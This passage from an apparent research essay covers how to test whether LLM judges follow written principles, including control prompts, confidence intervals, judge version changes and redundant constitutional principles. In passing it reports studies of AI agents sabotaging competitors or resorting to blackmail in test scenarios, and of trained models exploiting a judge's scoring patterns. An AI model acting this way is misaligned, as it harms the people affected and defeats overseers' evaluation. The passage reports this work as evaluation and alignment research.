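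The same problem affects one of the two repairs in Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), *PReMISE*. This repair keeps only the criteria on which human-preferred answers tend to score higher. It raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did worse with the selected criteria than with none.

Their other fix is better evidence that clear wording helps. An attacking model wrote answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and another model checked whether they did. The researchers then rewrote the criteria, for example by stating when a criterion applies and what it shouldn't reward. With the same judge, DeepSeek-V3, and an attacker that could read the new wording, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%.

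Agreement with human preferences barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.9%, so a test on ordinary pairs would have missed the improvement. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the successful attacks they checked. Still, better wording helped most on answers that only appear to meet the criterion, as one would expect. Telling the judge more forcefully to obey is less reliable, since Uyar's strict prompt helped Qwen but hurt Llama.

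### Separate votes

If a judge interprets each principle correctly but gives the wrong one too much weight, the developer can have a program do the weighing instead. The judge votes on one principle at a time, and the program combines the votes using weights that anyone can read. With refined principles, Clifford and colleagues found this only slightly less accurate, with majority vote matching 64.6% of the human labels and the AI judge 65.5%.

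The type of program should suit the rule. A decision tree becomes too large for anyone to read when the rule is a majority vote over many principles, even though trees look easy to inspect. Clifford and colleagues prove that, when the number of principles $d$ is odd and every principle applies, the tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points, which is 16,384 for 29 principles.

Asking the judge to score every criterion and then give its own verdict is a weaker remedy. Roy and colleagues tested this using seven sets of criteria. Compared with asking for a verdict directly, scoring first raised average agreement with human preferences by 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.2 points for DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 0.6 points for Kimi K2.5. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges that reasoned through four criteria were swayed more by padding and a confident tone than judges that gave a direct verdict.

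A stricter procedure in that study did better. The judge first collected quotations for each criterion, then scored the answers from those notes alone. When the researchers showed the judges false labels and then corrected the labels, 75% to 85% of verdicts changed under the other two procedures, but only 5% to 22% under this one. Most of the pairs were two versions of the same summary, and judges using this procedure usually declared a tie. A tie is the right verdict for those pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would change even fewer verdicts.

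Asking separate questions also has drawbacks. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, when Luna rated an explanation's general quality in a separate prompt, the rating was worse at predicting whether the advice would work, with an AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.94. The preceding question had apparently been influencing the quality rating. For a developer who wants each vote to reflect one principle, the lower figure is therefore the more accurate measure of how well the quality rating predicts.

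### Training on varied principles

Most judges learn from labels without the reasons behind them, so training can reward a judge for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B on labels alone raised its accuracy on one dataset from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. Training that also rewarded sound reasons raised that share to 54.0%.

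Yu and colleagues instead trained RewardAnything to apply whatever principle is in the prompt. They started from Qwen3-8B and trained it on about 4,000 lists of answers ranked under 150 principles, none of which appear in RABench. They produced the rankings much as they did for RABench, but without the human check.

For each list, the model writes several evaluations, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking. A formula gives each evaluation a reward, 85% of it for accuracy and 15% for format. Ranking a very bad answer above a very good one lowers the reward more than reversing two similar answers. Training then raises the probability of evaluations whose reward is above the average for the same list. The table shows accuracy on RABench for the full method and for versions that leave out or replace one part.

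| Judge | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| No written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Trained to imitate the evaluations | 62.3% |

Imitation training on the same data made the model perform worse than it did with no training, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. So varied principles aren't enough, and the training method matters a lot.

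The version without principles gives a rough minimum for the following rate. If the 32.6% of pairs it got wrong are the divergent ones, RewardAnything must be right on at least

$$\frac{81.9 - 67.4}{32.6} \approx 44\%$$

of those to reach 81.9%. This is only approximate, because the two versions had different training and may have different defaults. Part of the score may also reflect the labelling models' tastes.

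Results on RM-Bench make it less clear what the training taught. Yu and colleagues gave the judges a principle that puts accuracy above style and length. If training had mainly taught the model to follow that principle over a preference for polished answers, its scores should have risen most on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is the more polished one. But they rose more on the easy pairs (13 points, from 76.4% to 89.4%) than on the hard pairs (10 points, from 74.4% to 84.4%).

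Before training, Qwen3-8B was almost as accurate on hard pairs as on easy ones, so it had little bias toward polish to correct. The largest gains by subject were in code (18 points) and mathematics (13 points), where a judge has to find the mistake before it can apply the principle. Much of the improvement on this benchmark therefore probably came from getting better at detecting mistakes. GPT-4.1, which scored 85.7% on the easy pairs and 69.5% on the hard ones, is the kind of judge that would have been a better test of whether this training can overcome a default.

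## How should a complete test be run and read?

In this example, a developer tests whether a judge follows the principle "choose the answer that gives facts without advice", using the controls from the earlier sections. The numbers are invented, except where they come from a named study.

### The pairs and the five prompts

The developer collects pairs of answers to questions like the one about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. Both answers in a pair give the same facts, but only one adds a recommendation. Two people who never see the judge's verdicts mark which answer contains advice, and the developer keeps only the pairs they agree on.

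The judge then compares each pair ten times without the principle, five times in each order. On 400 pairs it prefers the answer with advice in at least eight runs, so these pairs are divergent. On another 200 it prefers the facts-only answer in at least eight runs, usually because the other answer's advice is poor. The developer drops every pair without a clear default and doesn't reuse the screening runs, because some pairs pass the screen by chance, and reusing their runs would make the judge look more responsive than it is.

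Next, the judge sees all 600 pairs under five prompts, which differ only in the principle:

1. No principle: "Which answer is better?"
2. The principle: "Choose the answer that gives facts without advice."
3. A paraphrase: "Pick the answer that informs the user and makes no recommendation." All the advice in these pairs takes the form of a recommendation, so this requires the same verdicts.
4. The reversed principle: "Choose the answer that gives advice as well as facts." Exactly one answer in each pair does, so this requires the opposite verdict every time.
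5. A placebo: "Choose the answer that spells the names of rivers correctly." None of the answers mentions a river.

The test takes 30,000 verdicts, with ten runs per pair under each prompt. At less than a cent each, the verdicts cost under $300 in total. Collecting 1,200 human labels at a dollar or more each costs at least four times as much.

The developer alternates between the prompts instead of finishing one before starting the next. A provider may change the model it serves partway through the test, so alternating spreads the effect of any change over all five prompts. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, balanced their conditions over time for similar reasons.

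Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran the same comparisons ten times at that setting. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gap between the models may come from the provider returning stored answers to repeated requests, which the study didn't prevent. The developer should turn off such caching where possible.

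### What each comparison estimates

The table gives the share of runs in which the judge picks the facts-only answer.

| Prompt | 400 divergent pairs | 200 agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No principle | 6% | 95% |
| Placebo | 10% | 94% |
| Principle | 62% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 96% |
| Reversed principle | 1% | 30% |

Each comparison between rows estimates something different:

| Comparison, on the divergent pairs | What it estimates | Result |
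|---|---|---|
| No principle, fresh runs | How often the judge departs from its default by chance | 6% |
| Placebo minus no principle | The effect of adding any instruction | 4 points |
| Principle minus placebo | The effect of this principle's content | 52 points |
| Principle minus paraphrase | The effect of wording | 4 points |
| Principle minus reversed principle | The effect of meaning, with most of the words unchanged | 61 points |

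The rate of following the principle is 62%, but the judge also picked the facts-only answer in 10% of the placebo runs, which used an irrelevant instruction. The content of the principle therefore accounts for 52 points. Subtracting the 6% from the fresh runs as well would count chance variation twice, because the 10% already includes it.

These are shares of verdicts for one particular answer, so the differences show which way the verdicts moved. Subtracting flip rates can miss a real shift if the judge also becomes more consistent, because the two effects can cancel out.

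The reversed principle rules out the possibility that the judge turns against its default whenever the prompt mentions advice. Such a judge would pick the facts-only answer on divergent pairs under the reversed principle, but this one does so in only 1% of runs. The 200 agreeing pairs, where the reversed principle contradicts the default, give a second test. On those pairs, the judge picks the answer with advice in 70% of runs, up from 6% under the placebo.

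The four-point wording effect is harder to judge. To say that wording makes no important difference, the developer has to choose a limit in advance, such as 10 points, and show that the whole interval around the estimate lies within it. Usami and colleagues likewise say of their own comparisons that failing to detect a difference isn't enough to call two results equal.

### How many divergent pairs are enough?

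The developer could have skipped the construction work and used 1,000 pairs from ordinary use, but in most such pairs both answers contain advice or neither does. If 5% are divergent, compared with 40% in the earlier example, only 50 of the 1,000 pairs can be used to measure the following rate.

For a following rate $s$ measured on $n$ unrelated pairs, with one verdict each, the usual 95% interval is

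$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At $s = 0.5$, the interval with 50 pairs extends about 14 points either side, from 36% to 64%. With 400 pairs, it extends about 5 points either side. Getting 400 divergent pairs from ordinary use would take about 8,000 pairs, and people would have to label all of them. A sample from ordinary use is still worth having, because a constructed set can't show how often the principle and the default disagree in practice.

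Subtracting the placebo result adds some uncertainty. The interval extends 5 to 7 points on either side of the 52-point difference, depending on whether the placebo moves the same pairs as the principle.

This formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true rate. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained that rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one.

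Repeating runs on the same pairs is no substitute for adding pairs. If a judge always gives the same verdict to the same prompt, ten runs on 50 pairs provide no more information than one. Pairs on the same topic also provide partly the same information. Suppose the 400 pairs cover 40 topics, ten pairs each, and the results for two pairs on one topic have a correlation of 0.2. The interval then widens to about 8 points either side, the same as for 143 unrelated pairs.

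A test can also be too small to detect the effect being studied. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect each of their measurements could reliably detect, which is about 2.8 standard errors. In 36 of 87 measurements, the estimated effect of rewording was smaller than that, and they call those results uninformative rather than null. By the same calculation, a test with 50 pairs, which has a standard error of 7 points, can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

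### What zero followed cases can show

If a judge follows the principle on none of the divergent pairs, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the true rate were certainly zero. A better method is to ask how high the rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing no successes. With a true rate of $s$, the chance of zero successes in $n$ unrelated pairs is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

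$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the judge follows the principle in zero out of 50 cases, its true rate of following could still be as high as about 6%. With zero out of 400, the rate could be as high as about 0.7%. The developer can conclude that this judge, with this prompt, rarely if ever follows the principle on cases like these. The result could be different for other kinds of cases.

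Usami and colleagues used such bounds to test whether judges prefer one of two identical answers. Qwen2.5-32B showed no preference in any of 102 pairs, which gives an upper bound of 2.9%. gpt-oss-120b showed a preference twice with one of its two prompts. Its rate was 2%, but the upper bound was 6.0%, above the researchers' limit of 5%. They concluded that the test had not shown the judge's rate to be low enough, which is a weaker claim than saying the rate is too high.

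Repeated runs on a single pair leave even more uncertainty. Ayyagari notes that if an answer wins none of five runs, its true chance of winning could still be anywhere from 0 to about 45%.

In the worked test, the judge picks the facts-only answer 6% of the time without any principle. Zero out of 400 with the principle would therefore be strange, and would suggest that the principle had strengthened the judge's default.

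### Shifts too small to change a label

A principle can shift the judge's probabilities without changing its most probable label. Suppose that on one mortgage pair, the facts-only answer has a probability of 1% under the placebo and 32% under the principle. The answer with advice is the most probable label both times, so comparing only the labels makes it look as if the judge ignored the principle.

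The developer can add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same verdict, then rescale the totals as in Constitutional AI. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this and describes a single yes-or-no verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability. The discarded information is often useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, verdicts based on the average of the judge's probabilities matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 comparisons than verdicts based on its most probable label.

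In the same study, GPT-4o's probabilities on one benchmark had an average spread of 0.065 when it chose between two answers directly and only 0.002 when it reasoned first. With a judge that reasons first, the developer therefore has to count verdicts over repeated runs. When a provider doesn't expose probabilities, Chen and colleagues suggest that the developer ask for a graded score and choose the cut-off. For instance, the judge could rate how much better one answer is, and the developer could see whether the principle changes the rating.

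A shift from 1% to 32% in favour of the facts-only answer shows that the judge doesn't completely ignore the principle, provided the placebo doesn't produce the same shift. But the judge still picks the wrong answer about two times in three, so the shift doesn't show that it follows the principle well enough. Graded training labels wouldn't fix this, because a label of 0.32 for the facts-only answer still teaches the preference model to favour advice, only less strongly.

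### Mild and strong divergences

An overall following rate of 62% can hide two different results. Suppose the developer sorts the 400 divergent pairs by the default probabilities recorded during screening. The judge slightly prefers the answer with advice in the mild half and greatly prefers it in the strong half. For simplicity, assume the pairs within each half are alike.

| Divergent pairs | Facts-only answer, placebo | Facts-only answer, principle | Odds multiplied by |
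|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mild | 19% | 92% | 49 |
| 200 strong | 1% | 32% | 47 |

The judge follows the principle on most mild divergences and fails on most strong ones. Yet the principle has almost the same effect on the odds in both halves. A simplified version of the model in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* describes this pattern:

$$\log\frac{p_{ic}}{1-p_{ic}} = q_i + \delta_c$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the probability of the facts-only answer on pair $i$ under prompt $c$, $q_i$ is the judge's default preference on that pair, and $\delta_c$ is how far the prompt shifts that preference. The same shift on every pair reverses weak preferences but not strong ones. The judge seems to treat the principle as one consideration among several, although the developer meant it to decide the answer.

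If the push itself were much smaller on the strong pairs, it would be more likely that the judge was refusing to apply the principle there or interpreting it as not covering those cases. Ten runs per pair are too few to tell a default of 1% from one of 5%, so this analysis needs output probabilities or many more runs.

The mix of mild and strong cases also determines how far the 62% applies elsewhere. If 80% of the divergent pairs in ordinary use are mild, the expected following rate is 80%, but if only 20% are mild, it is 44%. A developer who builds test cases should therefore compare their strength with the strength of the pairs that occur in ordinary use.

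### Reading the results

The developer should decide what counts as following or neglecting the principle before running the test. In this example, the judge follows the principle if it gives the verdict the principle calls for at least 80% of the time, and neglects it if that rate is less than 10 percentage points higher than with the placebo. The whole confidence interval has to meet the threshold for either result to count.

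| Reading | Principle, on divergent pairs | Paraphrase | Reversed principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | At least 80% correct, and far above the placebo | Same verdicts | Verdicts reverse |
| Neglects | Less than 10 points above the placebo | Same verdicts | Little response |
| Reacts to wording | Verdicts change, but about as much under the placebo or paraphrase | Different verdicts | Changes don't match the required verdicts |
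| Follows mild divergences only | Passes on mild pairs and fails on strong ones | Same verdicts | Same split |
| Redundant on these cases, following untested | Few or no divergent pairs | Same verdicts | Tests only the opposite principle |
| Inconclusive | Interval crosses a limit, or the judge often contradicts itself | Unclear | Unclear |

In the worked test, the overall rate of 62% has an interval of about 57% to 67%, so the judge doesn't pass as a whole. On the mild pairs the interval is 87% to 95%, which passes. On the strong pairs it is 26% to 39%, which fails, but the 31-point gain over the placebo is too large to call neglect. The result belongs in the fourth row.

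With 50 divergent pairs, the result could easily have been "inconclusive". If the judge had followed the principle on 38 of them, the interval would have been 63% to 86%, which includes the 80% limit. A judge that labels 1,000 agreeing pairs correctly still belongs in the "redundant" row, because none of those pairs tests whether it would give up its default.

A result in the "neglects" row does not identify the cause. The developer should first rule out a position effect as strong as Llama-3.1-8B's in Uyar's test, then run the separate checks for the other causes.

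### What to report

Someone reading the results needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see which cases it covers:

- the exact judge version, the dates, the temperature, any limit on reasoning, and whether caching was off
- the full text of every prompt, including the names of the labels
- the source of the pairs, and the divergence rate in a natural sample
- who established the principle verdicts, what they saw, and how often they agreed
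- the numbers of divergent, agreeing and undecided pairs
- the result for each prompt, with its interval and the number of runs in each order
- separate results for mild and strong divergences and for each topic
- ties, refusals and unreadable answers, counted separately
- the individual verdicts, so that others can recalculate the results

The judge's version matters because even neighbouring releases behave differently. In Ayyagari's study, repeated runs disagreed on 5.2% of Arena-Hard verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6. The two judges also ranked about 5 of 45 model pairs in opposite orders.

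Label names can change a judge's verdicts. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran one judge's prompt unchanged and found agreement at a kappa of 0.90 to 0.95. When the researchers replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, agreement with the original verdicts fell to 0.55 to 0.57. A developer who used "helpful" and "unhelpful" as labels in the facts-only test could bring back the preference that the principle is meant to override.

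Results for each topic matter because a good average can hide a failure. Under a strict prompt, a version of Qwen3.5-35B passed Usami and colleagues' overall test on 485 pairs, with about 80% of its verdicts correct. On the pairs that tested precise instruction-following, only 58 of its 154 verdicts (38%) were correct.

The report should give kappa as well as raw agreement for the people who supply the principle verdicts. Raw agreement between judges and people can also mislead. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that judges of that period could agree with people on more than 90% of individual answers and still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score.

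Errors in the principle verdicts also limit the range of following rates a test can show. If 10% of them are wrong, a judge that follows the principle perfectly scores 90%, and one that never follows it scores 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a smaller set of human labels to correct a related bias, in which a judge's errors distort the score of the model it evaluates. A developer who gets principle verdicts from a second model could make a similar correction by having people check a sample.

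Refusals can change the result as much as wrong verdicts do. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' relevance task, one Claude Sonnet judge refused 25% of requests and gave unreadable output for another 22%. Suppose a judge refuses 100 of 400 divergent pairs and follows the principle on 240 of the rest. The rate at which it follows the principle is 80% if the developer drops the refusals and 60% if the developer counts them as failures, so the report should give both rates.

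## Does a redundant principle still do anything?

Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs of answers with a principle in its prompt, then labels them again without it, with the same results. The preference model trains only on the answers and their labels, so its training data is identical in both cases and the principle can't affect the trained model through the labels. The resulting assistant would be the same whether the judge followed the principle or ignored it.

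That argument is correct, but it requires labels that are exactly the same, and training labels are often probabilities. A preference model that fits a label of $t$ perfectly gives the two answers scores that differ by

$$\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If the principle raises the winner's label from 0.55 to 0.85, the winner stays the same, but the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities rises from 0.20 to 1.73. Whether the change reaches the preference model depends on how the developer processes the labels. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers kept only the winner in one set of labels, which would erase the change. In another set, they limited every probability to between 0.40 and 0.60, so 0.85 would become 0.60.

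Deleting a redundant principle can also change the data when a program draws one principle at random for each comparison, as in Constitutional AI, because the redundant principle takes up comparisons that would otherwise use the others. If one of the 16 principles there were deleted, each of the other 15 would apply to roughly 760 more comparisons, and some labels would change if those 15 aren't redundant.

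### Effects that bypass the labels

Developers also use principles outside labelling. In the first phase of Constitutional AI, as Anthropic describes it, the model uses the principles to revise its own answers, so a principle that changes no labels could still change those revisions.

A principle can change how training text affects a model even when the decision in the text stays the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor. The agent declined to use those means in every training example. Training on ordinary examples of this kind reduced misbehaviour on similar tests from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions about values in the prompt, and removed the instructions before training. The best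 version of these examples reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

The agent made the right choice in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to reason about ethics in the second. So a principle that changes a model's reasons without changing its choices can have a large effect if the developer trains on the reasons. A preference model trained only on labels doesn't get that benefit.

### Cases outside the test

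A developer who finds no divergent pairs among 1,000 can rule out a divergence rate above about 0.3%. A dataset as large as the one in Constitutional AI could still contain up to about 550 divergent comparisons. These may be the ones the developer cares about most, since people often write principles with rare, serious cases in mind.

Even that bound assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this was enough for chat but not for agents. Anthropic's preference model seems to have had a similar gap. When the researchers used its scores to pick training examples for the agent scenarios, they got worse results than with a prompted AI judge, and they suspect that the preference model was poorly calibrated on those scenarios. A principle about respecting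 human oversight could well have been redundant for the chats but much needed for the agent records, although they didn't test this.

The cases can also change during a single training run. If a judge's scores are used directly as rewards, the judge keeps getting new answers as the model learns, including some that exploit patterns in its scoring. A principle that was redundant at the start of training may no longer be redundant by the end.

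### A new version of the judge

Redundancy also depends on the judge, and developers replace judges often. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of changing only the model. The old and new versions of three open models used the same rubric to score 348 machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions. Each version scored the proposals twice to show how much the scores would change without any replacement.

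The table shows how much the average score shifted, in standard deviations, and what share of the top 30% of proposals dropped out of the top 30% under the new version. The last column is that share minus the share that dropped out when the same version was run again.

| Replacement | Shift in average score | Top 30% replaced | Beyond a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
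| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The middle column exaggerates the effect of replacement for Qwen and Mistral, because most of their turnover would have happened anyway. Mistral's 59% is also close to the 70% that picking proposals at random would give. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its "top 30%" consisted largely of ties.

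Gemma is the clearest example of a changed standard. Its average barely moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. Commercial models shift too. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off.

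Every prompt in the main comparison included the rubric, so the study doesn't measure how the judge's default scoring changed. It does show that a written standard alone doesn't keep verdicts stable when the judge model is replaced. The rubric's wording may also need rechecking after a replacement. A paraphrase restored some of the spread in the new Mistral's scores, while the old version scored about the same under both wordings.

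In an earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that accuracy on pairs of answers changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax M2 models. This is only limited reassurance, because two judges that are each right on 86% of pairs can still differ on as many as 28% of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

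Switching to another developer's model is probably riskier. The models Buyl and colleagues tested differed widely in how often their defaults went against the same list of principles. When Anthropic researchers compared models on hard value conflicts, they found that OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often emphasised emotional depth. A principle of preferring the warmer answer might therefore be redundant for a Gemini judge but not for an OpenAI one.

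### Defaults that came from principles

A judge may agree with a principle because its developer trained it on that principle or a similar one. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible answers. Suppose a developer uses one of those later versions as a judge and finds that adding a principle from the constitution to the prompt changes no labels. The principle may be redundant there only because training on it has already shaped how the judge labels by default, and deleting it from the prompt would not undo that training.

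A researcher could test this by training two copies of a judge, one with the principle and one without, and comparing their defaults. The nearest evidence is about how models act rather than how they judge. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

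OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that made good choices, and another copy on documents about AIs that made bad ones. After further training in reasoning, the copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. They scored about the same on most chat tests, and the average difference on agent tests wasn't significant. These documents described fictional scenarios and didn't explain a constitution, so the two results can both be right. But a developer can't assume that a principle has become part of a judge's default because it appeared in the training data.

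A constitution may still be worth showing to a model that was already trained on it. For another dataset, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite draft answers with the relevant part of the constitution in the prompt. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. They don't report results for rewriting without the constitution, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting itself.

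It is risky to delete a principle that the current judge has already learned. If the next judge learns only from the current judge's verdicts, it isn't trained on the principle itself, and those verdicts may match the principle on common cases but conflict with it on rare ones that nobody checked.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

Anthropic's 2023 study of general and specific principles can look like evidence that specific principles are redundant. The researchers wrote four principles to discourage each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power. A feedback model with 175 billion parameters used these principles to label pairs of answers to about 99,000 questions. It then labelled the same pairs using nine broad principles, all versions of "do what's best for humanity". The researchers trained a preference model on each set of labels.

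On some traits, the model trained on the general labels did nearly as well as the one trained on the specific labels. It did poorly on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where it chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a separate test of ordinary harmlessness, the general labels worked better than the specific ones.

Similar results on a trait could mean that the feedback model inferred the specific principles from the general one, making them redundant once the general one was in the prompt. That is a weaker claim than saying the model would have given the same labels with no principle at all, which the study can't establish because it never tested that condition. The results would also have been similar if the model had ignored both the general and the specific principles. And the comparison is between trained preference models,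 which can score alike on a test even if many of their training labels differed.

The differences are more informative than the similarities because they indicate that the feedback model didn't ignore the principles altogether. The questions, answers and feedback model were the same, so the gap on identity and the opposite gap on harmlessness must come mainly from the principles.

One of the four identity principles favours the answer that shows "greater belief in the continuity of identity". Another favours the answer that avoids implying that an AI has a persistent identity. When only one of two answers claims a continuous identity, these principles require opposite verdicts. Each applied to about 5,000 pairs, so a researcher could use the old labels to check whether the feedback model's choices were also opposite.

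Later work suggests that the choice of principles does matter. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko et al., 2025) used a graph-based method to select principles from an existing constitution, and safety measures improved while general reasoning stayed strong. If all the principles had been redundant, selecting among them should have made no difference. The paper also found that people's preferences matched positively worded principles better, while the trained models did better on negatively worded ones, so a principle that people already agree with isn't necessarily one that a model will follow.

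Specific principles also limit how a judge can interpret a general one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that a model fills in a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data, in ways that are hard to detect before deployment. The 2023 study acknowledges the same problem. A specific principle that changes no labels today agrees with how the current judge reads the general one, but the next judge may read the general one differently.

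### Redundant and followed, or redundant and neglected

Whether a redundant principle offers any protection depends on what the judge would do if its default were wrong. Suppose the politeness principle is redundant on a developer's 100,000 pairs. Then the developer starts collecting pairs from angry customers, and the judge's default goes against the principle on 10% of them. With a divergence rate $d$ and a following rate $s$, the share of wrong labels is

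$$d(1-s)$$

A judge that follows the principle on 90% of divergent pairs will get 1,000 of the next 100,000 labels wrong, while one that ignores the principle will get 10,000 wrong. On the original pairs $d$ was zero, so both judges got every label right.

More of the original pairs wouldn't have helped to tell the two judges apart, because the judges give different labels only on divergent pairs. If the principle raised the probability of the polite answer and a placebo didn't, that would show that the judge responds to the principle. The principle might still lose to a strong default for the blunt answer.

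If the judge changes, the new judge's following rate is the one that matters, and it could be low even if the old judge followed the principle perfectly. The developer therefore has to measure the default again and repeat the test. This needn't take long. Zhang and Yang propose checking each new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases before using it. Their cases test general quality, so a developer would have to add divergent pairs for each principle.

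A written principle also has a use that doesn't depend on the judge. OpenAI describes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as a framework for training and evaluation inside the company and a reference point for critics outside it. If a developer deletes the politeness principle because it changes no labels, and the next judge prefers blunt answers, outsiders can't tell whether the preference is a fault or intended.
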